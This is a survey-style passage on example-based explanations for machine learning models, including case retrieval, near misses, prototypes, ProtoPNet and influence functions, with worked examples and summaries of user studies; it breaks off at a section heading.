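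Which past scans count as similar depends on the radiologist's task. *Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that search hospital archives for scans resembling a new one. A radiologist making a diagnosis wants cases with lesions of a similar form, one monitoring a treatment wants similar changes in volume, and one working in an emergency cares about where the lesion is and how urgent it is. Current systems merge all of these into a single measure of similarity, and none lets the radiologist choose between them when searching. No commercial system of this kind exists for clinical radiology.

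The trials that Spada and colleagues list support showing similar cases to doctors more than they support using those cases to explain a model. In one trial, nine readers classified lung scans more accurately, and agreed with one another more often, when they saw the three most similar scans with their classifications. In another, retrieved reference patterns cut reading time by 31.3%. But a past scan with a reliable diagnosis can help a doctor diagnose a patient even if it has nothing to do with how a network reached its prediction.

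### Stronger cases and near misses

A more distant case can be more useful than the closest one. *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) argues for choosing cases by how well they serve as explanations. One option is a case with the same outcome that lies nearer the boundary between outcomes than the case being explained. For example, a refusal at an income of 30 is easier to accept if the user sees that an applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 12 was also refused (42 − 2 × 12 = 18) than if the user sees a refused applicant with an income of 31. This works only if the user already knows that a higher income helps.

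A near miss is a case that closely resembles the one in question but has the other outcome. The term comes from Patrick Winston's 1970 work on machine learning. Rabold et al. (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, illustrate it with toy blocks. Two pillars with a roof across them form an arch. If the pillars touch, the structure is a near miss, which shows that an arch needs the gap. A tower of cubes isn't an arch either, but it differs from one in so many ways that we learn very little from it.

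A program can construct a near miss or select one from existing cases. *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses* (2023), which is about distinguishing facial expressions of pain from those of disgust, selects the most similar example in the opposite class.

Dina is a near miss for the refused applicant. Comparing the two correctly draws attention to debt and employment, but the applicant might wrongly conclude that matching Dina on either one would have been enough. Lowering the debt to 9 leaves the score just short of 20, and a third year of employment adds nothing at a debt of 12. An approved applicant with a debt of 8 and the same other figures would be much more informative, but the bank may have no such person on file.

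Hanawa and colleagues' second test would count Dina as a failure because her outcome differs from the predicted one. That makes sense if the aim is for predictions to look reasonable, but it is a bad policy if the user has to judge whether the prediction is right. An experiment by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, shows this. They showed bird photographs to 60 people without special training, told them which species a program had named for each, and asked whether the program was correct. With each photograph, 33 participants saw five training images of the named species, while the other 27 saw one image from each of the five species that the program ranked as most likely.

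People who saw only pictures of the named species rejected 22.28% of the wrong answers. Many bird species look alike, so five pictures of the wrong one can seem convincing. People who also saw rival species rejected 49.31% of the wrong answers, and their overall accuracy was higher, at 64.58% compared with 54.55%. However, they accepted fewer correct answers, 79.78% instead of 90.99%.

Whether it helps to show people rival species depends on how often the program is wrong. The study used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the program was right on 88.59% of the full test set. If people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates there, those who saw one species would be correct about 83% of the time and those who saw rival species about 76%, so both groups would do better by accepting every answer. People might behave differently if errors were rarer, but on these figures rival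 species are worth showing mainly where errors are common or where accepting one is especially harmful.

### Linking parts of an image to past cases

A user who sees two whole images side by side has to guess which part of them matters. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, offer two methods that mark the relevant parts. The first uses the grid of activations that an image network computes, in which each cell corresponds to a region of the image. It runs as follows:

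1. Find the cell that contributed most to the prediction.
2. Retrieve the 50 nearest training images.
3. Search them for the cell with the most similar activations, skipping cells that contributed little to the classification of their own image.
4. Draw a box around the matching region in each of the two images.

The second method cuts images into patches of similar pixels instead, so it also works for networks without such a grid. In one of the researchers' examples, a network labeled a zebra as a fence. The highlighted parts were blue background and grass, which suggests that the network had learned to associate these with fences. This is useful for a developer to know, and a whole picture of a fence might not have revealed it.

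Kenny and colleagues then tested the boxes on 163 people, who rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that a program's labels were correct. Of the 32 labels, 24 were wrong, and each person saw 12 of these with a neighbor alone and 12 with a neighbor and boxes.

The boxes made a difference only for some ambiguous images, such as one of a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labeled "lemon". In one of the two image sets, the average rating for the ambiguous items was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. The researchers interpret this as better calibration, since the boxes let people see that the network had identified something that was actually in the image.

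This is plausible for the pie, but the evidence is weak. The researchers selected the ambiguous images after seeing the ratings, and the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The difference also consists of people becoming more lenient toward labels that are wrong according to the dataset.

### Predicting a model and catching its errors

If neighbors help people understand a model, people who see them should be better at predicting its outputs. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested this with 149 people and a network that sorted images into baseball and not baseball. In three rounds of 20 images, participants gave their own answer for each image, predicted the network's answer and then learned what it was. In the last two rounds, one group also saw each image's four nearest neighbors, based on features that the network had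 extracted.

In the final round, the group with neighbors correctly predicted an average of 14.3 of the 20 answers, compared with 12.8 for the other group. The difference is reliable, but the program was right on 14 images in every round, so anyone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14. The neighbors also helped less, or made predictions worse, when few of them matched the program's answer.

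People who saw neighbors also unexpectedly got worse at recognizing baseball themselves. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first round to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, while the other group stayed at about 98%. Seeing which images the network placed close together seems to have changed how people saw the images.

In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) studied how people who know nothing about the subject matter judge a model's predictions. They asked 98 native English speakers to check a network that classifies handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each participant judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong, using three training images from the predicted class. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbors, and the other saw images picked by a new method.

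That method first finds which regions of an image matter most for recognizing each digit. It builds a typical image of the digit from the median value of every pixel across the training images, then picks the three training images that differ least from the typical one in the important regions. These images were farther from the image in question than ordinary neighbors were (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92), but closer to the typical digit (4.14 against 5.55).

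| | Ordinary neighbors | Feature-guided neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong predictions (1–5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rated correctness of right predictions (1–5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of predictions judged accurately | 65% | 70% |
| Time per item | 15.68 s | 12.93 s |

Unlike the rival birds, the new method made people more skeptical of wrong predictions without making them doubt the right ones. The two groups did not differ reliably in how helpful they found the images or how much they trusted the system. The gains are modest and were measured on a single set of clean, centered digits.

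The selected images are also probably no longer neighbors of the image the participant has to judge, because the formula that ranks them compares each candidate with the typical digit, not with that image. As written, the formula would pick the same three images for everything the network labels as a 4, so they can't show why the network misread a particular image. The examples probably helped because people who don't read Kannada need to know what a normal 4 looks like before they can tell that something isn't one.

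## Exemplars and prototypes

In Ford and Keane's study, typical Kannada digits helped people more than the digits closest to the one they were judging. But a typical case still has many features, and the user has to work out which ones matter. Catherine Elgin's theory of exemplification, which Páez borrowed for explainable AI, describes how people do this. The philosopher Sara Mann applies the theory to image classifiers in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI* (2024).

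### How an example shows a feature

Elgin's standard case of exemplification is a paint company's color card. To exemplify a shade of blue, the card has to be that shade. Anyone can declare that a pencil stands for a robin, but the pencil still doesn't show what robins look like. The card must also refer to the shade. A photograph of a robin in a birch tree isn't an example of a robin if someone uses it only to illustrate birches.

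The card is selective too, since only its color counts, not its size or shape. Finally, the customer has to know how paint cards work to interpret it correctly. Someone who expected the paint to be rectangular would misread the card, just as someone who concluded from a field guide that robins are flat would misread the drawing.

Interpretation also involves knowing how far an example generalizes. If a picture shows a robin with a red breast, the viewer needs to know whether all robins have one, or most, or only a few. The viewer can't tell from the picture alone, because what it shows about other robins depends on how someone chose it. Elgin calls whatever makes an example easier to interpret "stage setting", such as an arrow pointing to the breast or a comparison with a similar species.

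### Samples and exemplars

Mann imagines someone who wants to know why birdwatchers assign certain birds to an unfamiliar species. A photograph shows an odd-looking member of the species among several other unfamiliar birds. A drawing in a field guide shows a typical member, emphasizing its distinctive marks and leaving out the rest. Mann calls examples like the photograph "samples" and examples like the drawing "exemplars". People choose or design an exemplar to show its audience which features matter. The difference is one of degree, so a clear enough photograph can be an exemplar. In these terms, the paint company's sample card is an exemplar, despite its name.

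Mann is concerned with why a classifier puts certain images in a class, rather than why it classified one particular image as it did. Someone who understands this should be able to judge whether new images belong to the class. By this standard, Mann finds that most existing methods provide samples:

- Some methods show real images from a class and leave users to work out what these have in common. A person who sees several robins will probably assume that the birds matter, when the classifier may be responding to watermarks or backgrounds.
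- Heat maps mark the regions of an image that most influenced its classification. This reduces the guessing, but a region has many features, and it's often unclear whether the same ones matter in other images.
- Feature visualization generates an artificial image that makes the network's score for a class as high as possible. Mann considers this the closest to an exemplar, since most of what the image contains is there because it raises the score. But with few constraints the results are surreal, and the constraints that make them look natural also bring back irrelevant features.

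A short caption can be enough to turn a sample into an exemplar. Omar, one of the past borrowers in the loan example, had the same income and debt as the refused applicant and eight more years of employment, and the bank refused him too. Omar's file alone doesn't show which of these facts it is meant to illustrate. A caption could say that eight more years of employment made no difference at a debt of 12. It has to mention the debt because Mann also wants exemplars to have a clear scope, and employment does count for applicants with debts below 10.

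Whoever writes that caption must already understand the model, which is one of three objections Mann considers. Mann replies that examples can be used for discovery as well as teaching. In one project, researchers generated images for each of about 10,000 units in a network and learned things about it that nobody had known. The reply is fair, but those researchers had to interpret the images without captions. An ornithologist can check a drawing against what people already know about robins, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about a new network. So a supposed exemplar of a network's behavior needs testing, for instance by seeing whether it helps people predict how the network will classify new images.

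Another objection is that networks may rely on features that people cannot understand. The main evidence is adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people often see no change, but the network's answer changes completely. Mann cites an experiment in which people correctly predicted a network's answers to adversarial images when they had only a few labels to choose from, and other work that found units corresponding to familiar things such as snow and ovens. Mann adds that if the features are unintelligible, other kinds of explanation will probably fail as well. This defends exemplars against rival methods, but users would still lack an explanation they could understand.

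The remaining objection is that a network's representation of a robin may leave out size and pose, while any picture of a bird must show it in some pose. Mann answers that a picture can show that robins have beaks without being about the beak's position. This seems right, since field guides use pictures this way.

### Choosing typical cases and criticisms

A prototype is a case, or part of a case, that is typical of a class. In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that prototypes alone are not enough, because people tend to overgeneralize from them. Their method, MMD-critic, also picks out criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

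The method needs a function k that says how similar two cases are. It chooses prototypes that match the whole set of data as closely as possible, according to a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, z) + average k(z, z′)

Here x and x′ range over the data, and z and z′ over the prototypes. The discrepancy is small when the prototypes resemble the data without all resembling one another. Trying every possible set of prototypes would take too long, so the method adds them one at a time, each time choosing the case that helps most. It then looks for criticisms where the following quantity is farthest from zero:

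f(x) = average similarity of x to the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes

An extra term keeps the criticisms from all being alike.

Suppose the bank has refused four people with debts of 11, 12, 13 and 20. Let the similarity of two debts be 1 if they are equal, 0.5 if they differ by 1, and 0 if they differ by 2 or more. The best single prototype is the debt with the highest average similarity to the group, which is 12, with an average of (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. For each remaining debt, f is its average similarity to the group minus its similarity to the prototype. For 11 and 13, f is 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125. For 20, f is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, which is farther from zero, so 20 becomes the criticism.

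A user who sees both cases learns that most of the refused applicants had debts of about 12 and that one owed much more. This describes the people the bank refused, but it doesn't show how the model used their debts. The similarity function in this example doesn't depend on the model, and Kim and colleagues left functions that depend on it for future work. Prototypes chosen this way are best seen as background knowledge that a user can draw on when interpreting a prediction.

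Kim and colleagues count a method as interpretable if users can correctly and efficiently predict its results. In a pilot study, they asked people to assign a new image to one of two groups. Participants saw all the images in each group, a random selection, the prototypes, or the prototypes with criticisms. One participant commented that prototypes with criticisms caused less confusion than looking for patterns in "a ton of images". But only three people took part, answering 21 questions each, so the pilot is very weak evidence.

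The choice of cases also affects how far people trust a model. Auditors have limited time and usually see a model's explanations for only a few cases. Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2023), in *Caution to the Exemplars*, tested this effect with 320 participants, using one set of images and one of tabular data. They compared unambiguous cases, where human raters agreed on the correct label, with ambiguous ones, where raters disagreed. When the explanations were plausible, unambiguous cases increased trust. When the explanations were highly implausible, unambiguous cases reduced trust by making the implausibility easier to notice. The effects also varied between images and tabular data.

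A company could make its model seem more trustworthy just by choosing clear cases for the audit, if the explanations sound sensible. Mann's exemplars are clear cases by design. They work well for teaching someone what a class looks like, but an auditor should probably see some criticisms as well.

### Networks that compare parts with prototypes

MMD-critic can be run without touching a model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, instead built prototypes into a network. Their prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, identifies 200 species of birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It makes a prediction as follows:

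1. Ordinary image-processing layers turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of activations, with one cell per region and a list of at least 128 numbers in each cell.
2. The network has ten prototypes for each species, and each prototype is a list of the same length. The network calculates the squared distance d² between every prototype and every cell.
3. It turns each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite.
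4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest score in the grid.
5. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to give a total for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bird's head scored 6.499 against the head of a typical red-bellied woodpecker, and its wing scored 4.392 against a typical wing. If both weights were 1, these matches would add 10.891 to the total for that species.

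The network needs no labels for parts such as heads or wings. Training pulls at least one cell of each photograph toward a prototype of its own species and pushes its cells away from the prototypes of other species. The procedure then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so every prototype corresponds to a real patch the user can look at. A final step pushes the weights between prototypes and other species toward zero, so the network makes little use of the fact that a bird doesn't look like something else.

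ProtoPNet is a new kind of model rather than a post hoc method. Unlike the neighbors in a twin-system, its prototypes help produce the prediction, so removing one takes a term out of the sum and can change the answer. A bank that already uses an ordinary network therefore can't explain its past refusals this way. It would have to train a replacement, and the prototypes would explain only the replacement's decisions. Any loss of accuracy may be small. Chen and colleagues built six versions, each on a different standard network, and the largest drop was 3.5 percentage points. Two of the six were more accurate than the networks they were based on.

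### What the matching patches leave out

Chen and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's reasoning as transparent, which is true of the final sum, since anyone can check it. But the layers that produce the grid are as opaque as those of any other network, so users can see that a head scored 6.499 but not why.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, show that patches with similar numbers can look different to people. In one experiment, they added invisible noise to photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly. The network still classified the species correctly, but it matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach with a very high score. In another, they compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, which leaves slight traces. When they gave the trained network uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity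 scores dropped sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same. The network had been relying partly on the compression traces, which the displayed patches did not reveal.

The noise experiment matters less in practice because somebody has to design the noise, whereas accidental differences between image files are common, for example when hospitals use different scanners. Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that anyone can see that a stomach isn't a head, but a similar mismatch in a medical scan could easily go unnoticed. They urge caution but don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

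The displayed patch can also be misleading about location, because a cell's numbers in a deep network may depend on the entire image, not just the cell's own region. *ProtoMask* (2025) notes that changes outside the highlighted region can therefore affect the score.

Even if every match made sense, the few that a user sees may not account for the decision. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate this with an invented network that has five prototypes and distinguishes two kinds of penguins:

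| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image 1 | Score in image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The totals for the first image are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as royal. The totals for the second are 137 and 115, so the network classifies it as emperor. The strongest match in both images is the royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8. If the network displays only its strongest match, both images get the same explanation despite their different classifications.

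Soria and colleagues then calculated how many of the strongest matches a user would need to see to be certain of a real network's answer. They assumed that every other prototype could score anything from zero up to the weakest match on the list. The average was 8.8 for handwritten digits, 24.9 for cars and 239.3 for birds. For cars, it was 12.3 when the network was right and 140.6 when it was wrong. Some combinations of scores that the calculation allows may never occur in a real image, so fewer matches might be enough in practice. But it is reasonable to expect certainty from a model promoted as showing the basis for its answers, and hardly anyone would read through 239 matches to get it.

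### Tests with people

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. They recruited 50 people for each task and hid the species names. In one task, people saw a single ProtoPNet prediction with its matching patches and judged whether it was correct. They accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. In another, people saw the explanations for four candidate species and had to choose the right one. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. People shown heat maps from an ordinary network succeeded 71.2% of the time, but in the first task, people shown heat maps accepted 67.2% of the wrong predictions.

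Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores for ProtoTree (0.06) and no statistically significant relationship with them for ProtoPNet.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to the design of these tests, arguing that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that the tests hid the similarity scores and separated the prototypes by species, which many of these networks don't do. The objection about scores is a good one, because users who can't see them don't know which matches counted most. However, Kim, Meister and colleagues simplified the display after pilot studies. A full ProtoPNet explanation includes ten prototypes, their source images, heat maps, scores and weights, and untrained users probably wouldn't do much better if they saw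 all of that.

### Repairs, and the method in 2025 and 2026

A patch from a training photograph is a sample in Mann's sense. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ProtoPNet that sorts pictures of neighborhoods by house price. Each patch is large enough to contain several things, so users can't tell which thing suggests a high price.

Several researchers have tried to clarify what each prototype represents. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* applies a further method after training to explain ProtoPNet's prototypes, although the model was supposed not to need post hoc explanation. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, illustrate each prototype with several patches, so that a user may notice, for instance, that they are all the same shade of blue. This makes guessing easier, but as Elhadri and colleagues observe, users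 still have to infer what the patches have in common.

Others change what the network compares. *ProtoMask* first divides the image into meaningful segments and confines the highlighting to them. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) replaces distance with a measure from psychology that bases similarity on the features two things share and the features only one of them has. The network can then output those features to explain why it rated two things as similar. This addresses Hoffmann and colleagues' criticism more directly than extra patches do, but it helps only if people can recognize the features, which the network also learns. In tests on handwritten digits, many of them looked like pen strokes.

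Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on prototype networks from 2019 to 2025, 42 of them about images. They conclude that these networks haven't yet become a competitive alternative to post hoc methods, mainly because of the number and quality of the prototypes. The number of papers rose until 2023 and then fell. They suggest that the fall may partly reflect how they searched, but that the unsolved problems may also have slowed the field.

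*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) lists medical uses such as grading lung nodules and predicting survival, and separates networks that match parts of an image from those that match whole patients. In *Beyond $L_2$*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) note that many recent networks measure similarity by comparing the directions of two lists of numbers instead of the distance between them, and that this change has been the main reason for their improved accuracy. The paper extends the earlier calculation to these networks, so that researchers can compare how many matches each design needs to guarantee an answer.

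Progress in making the matches look right to people is harder to judge. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes that resemble the input 17.06% more closely, on average, than those of the best earlier method. This figure comes from software that approximates human judgments of similarity, because the researchers considered a study with people infeasible. Kim, Meister and colleagues paid $70 for one of their studies with 50 participants, though they say designing such a study takes much more time and skill than money.

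## Training examples that influenced a prediction

An ordinary network's training cases affect its predictions through the weights, whereas ProtoPNet compares new cases with stored ones. A training case is an influential example if the prediction would have been noticeably different had the model never trained on it.

The answer can be very different from what resemblance suggests. Suppose a model predicts y from x with the formula y = θx, where θ is a single number set by training. The training cases, written as (x, y), are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). Least squares picks the θ that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

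θ = (sum of xy) / (sum of x²) = (1 + 4 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 23/14 ≈ 1.64

For a new case with x = 2, the model predicts 3.29. The most similar training example is (2, 2), which has the same x. Without it, the prediction would rise to 3.80. Without (3, 6), the prediction would fall to 2.00. The less similar example, (3, 6), therefore has the larger effect and is the reason the model predicts so much more than 2.

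The most direct way to measure how a training example influenced a prediction is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the predictions. This is called leave-one-out retraining. It is quick for a line fitted to three points, but retraining a large network even once takes a lot of computation, and the method requires a separate retraining for every training example.

### Deriving the influence function

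Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. An influence function estimates the effect of removing a case from the trained model alone, with no retraining. It relies on the loss L(z, θ), a number that is small when a model with parameters θ fits the case z well. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Training has found the parameters at which the average loss over all n cases is lowest. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the lowest point the gradient of the average loss is zero, since otherwise a small step would reduce the loss further.
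2. Now give one case z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes the average loss plus ε × L(z, θ). Each case already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z.
3. The extra weight adds ε × ∇L(z) to the gradient, and the parameters have to shift until the total is zero again. How far they shift depends on the Hessian H, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. If the loss curves steeply, a short move is enough. In symbols, H × (shift per unit of ε) + ∇L(z) = 0, so the shift per unit of ε is −H⁻¹∇L(z).
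4. Multiplying by −1/n gives the effect of removing z: change in parameters ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z).
5. The gradient of the loss on a new case z′ converts this into an effect on that case: change in loss on z′ ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹∇L(z). The raised T means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products.

A positive result means the model would fit z′ worse without z. If z′ is labeled with the model's own prediction, this means z supported the prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same convention, so removing a training example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and removing one with a negative score should raise it.

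The formula differs from a measure of similarity in two ways. Cases that the model fits badly have larger gradients, so outliers can have a lot of influence. The formula also includes the Hessian, which Koh and Liang describe as capturing the "resistance" of the other training cases. A case has more influence if it moves the parameters in a direction that barely increases the loss on the others.

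Koh and Liang illustrate this with a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. For one image of a 7, some of the harmful training images were also 7s. They differed so much from the new image in the features the model used that they made the model less confident it was a 7. A user looking for similar images with the same label would not identify them as harmful. With a similar classifier for all ten digits, Koh and Liang removed each of the 500 most influential images one at a time and retrained the model, and the actual changes closely matched the estimates.

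### Why the estimate can be too small

The line through three points shows how the formula can fail even in a simple model. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for a case is −x × (y − θx). The second derivative for each case is x², so the Hessian summed over all three cases is 14. Using the sum instead of the average accounts for the factor 1/n.

For (3, 6), the error y − θx is 6 − 4.93 = 1.07, and the gradient is −3 × 1.07 = −3.21. Dividing by 14 gives a predicted change in θ of −0.23. But without the third point, θ is 5/5 = 1, so the actual change is −0.64.

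| Case removed | Predicted change in θ | Actual change in θ | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.05 | +0.05 | 1/14 |
| (2, 2) | +0.18 | +0.26 | 4/14 |
| (3, 6) | −0.23 | −0.64 | 9/14 |

The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the full data. Removing (3, 6) also removes its contribution of 9 from the Hessian, which falls from 14 to 5. A case's leverage is its share of the full Hessian, here 9/14. Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage gives the correct value, 0.23 / (5/14) = 0.64.

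In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) recommend this correction for models in general. It is exact for least squares and approximate for most other models. They removed 0.1% to 5% of the training cases for classifiers of images, emails and sounds, then retrained the classifiers. The ordinary formula typically underestimated the effects of the removals, while the corrected one came close.

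In another test, they added a photograph of a car, mislabeled as a truck, to the training data. The ordinary formula again tended to underestimate how much that photograph affected the prediction, which is worrying because people use influence functions to find mislabeled examples. The correction makes little difference when there are far more cases than parameters, but many modern models have more parameters than cases.

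### What goes wrong in large networks

The derivation assumes that training reached a single lowest point. A neural network usually has many low points, and developers often stop training before it reaches any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with retraining and traced most of the disagreement to three causes:

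- The formula describes a shift from the current parameters, but retraining from scratch starts at random weights and can end at a different low point.
- The Hessian may have no usable inverse where the loss is flat or curves downward. The standard remedy, called damping, adds a constant along the table's diagonal, which in effect holds the parameters close to their current values.
- If training stopped early, retraining without a case also trains the model for longer, and much of the change may come from the extra training.

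Errors from the mathematical approximations were at least ten times smaller in most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula accurately estimates something different, roughly how the model would change if it dropped this case but kept its predictions close to what they are now. They argue that this is still useful for finding mislabeled cases. It is less satisfactory for a user who is told that the prediction would have been different without a certain case, because nobody has established that.

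The question of which training examples influenced a prediction may not have a single answer. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training uses random starting weights and random batches, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. They propose asking how the data affect the distribution of outputs over many runs. For example, a training example might make the outputs vary much more without changing their average. Influence functions also follow from this approach, without assuming that the training loss has a single minimum, which justifies using them on neural networks better than the original derivation does.

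Several cases can also have a large combined effect even when each has little effect alone. Suppose that (3, 6) appears twice in the training data, so θ is 41/23, or 1.78. Removing one copy lowers θ by only 0.14, but removing both lowers it by 0.78. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that standard influence functions can't capture such interactions, because they estimate a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members. This is a serious problem for language models, which learn to predict the next word or word fragment (a token) from huge collections of text. The same fact may appear in dozens of documents, so removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

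### How the approximations differ

A language model with a hundred million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries. Nobody can store that table, let alone invert it, so every practical method replaces it with something simpler. Three common choices are:

- GradSim ignores curvature altogether and compares the gradients of the training text and the output directly. It is by far the cheapest.
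- TrackStar estimates curvature from how the gradients vary together across many texts, and plays down the directions that dominate the outputs under study.
- K-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the error signals that training sends back through it. In theory, this comes closest to the true Hessian.

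Another family of methods follows the training run step by step instead of looking only at the finished model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that these methods assume a simple training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, although developers nearly always use a more complicated one, AdamW. They derived a version for AdamW and compared its rankings of training cases with the actual effects of leaving a case out of one training step. For the language model GPT-2, the new version raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate tested. For a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. The errors grow with the size of each step and the number of steps remaining, so the estimates are least reliable for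 cases used early in training.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train one copy of a model toward a text it has generated and another copy away from it, then look for the training passages on which the two copies differ most. They reason that if a passage influenced the output, training on the output should also affect how the model handles the passage. To test this, they removed the top passages for four generated texts and retrained the model. Its loss on those texts rose more than it did after removing the passages chosen by keyword search, TrackStar or a text-similarity method. The test covered only four texts, but it is one of the few comparisons that retrain a language model from scratch.

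### A controlled evaluation from November 2026

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the training texts that these methods rank highest have anything to do with the output. They trained GPT-2 models on collections of between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, as follows:

1. They chose a property, such as a point of grammar or a fact, and filtered out every training sentence they could find that had it.
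2. They trained one model on all the text and another on the filtered text. They then kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so that the removed sentences were probably responsible for the correct answers.
3. They used GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC to rank a sample of about five million training sentences, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

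Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The main ranking scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. This helps isolate the property being tested, but requires somebody who already knows which version is correct. For comparison, the researchers also ranked training sentences with BM25, a standard keyword search formula that does not use the model.

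| Property | Best influence method: share of top ten with the property | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% | lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | about the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | up to 35% | lower |
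| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

K-FAC did best on all four points of grammar and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest. Keyword search scored perfectly on "himself" because the two sentences differ only in the pronoun, so it finds sentences containing that word. It did poorly on facts partly because the test subtracts the scores for "Paris is in Germany" from those for "Paris is in France", which leaves only the words "France" and "Germany". It improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

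Many of the top sentences that lacked the property were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", because both link "boy" to a masculine pronoun. But words like "his" and "not" are common, so some sentences of this kind would appear in any random list.

Facts were harder to trace to training sentences. For the Wikipedia model, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both things that the fact relates, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to a step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

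The estimates could still be right despite these figures. The researchers retrained without all the sentences that had a property, not without the particular sentences the methods picked, so a sentence lacking the property may still have influenced the answer. They cite other recent work on 15 points of grammar, in which removing such indirectly influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random.

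Facts were also hard to isolate. Filtering reduced the models' accuracy on them by less than four percentage points, which left only 52 and 261 facts to test. The researchers trained each model only once, although they knew that influence estimates vary between training runs.

### Other benchmarks, and whether the methods agree

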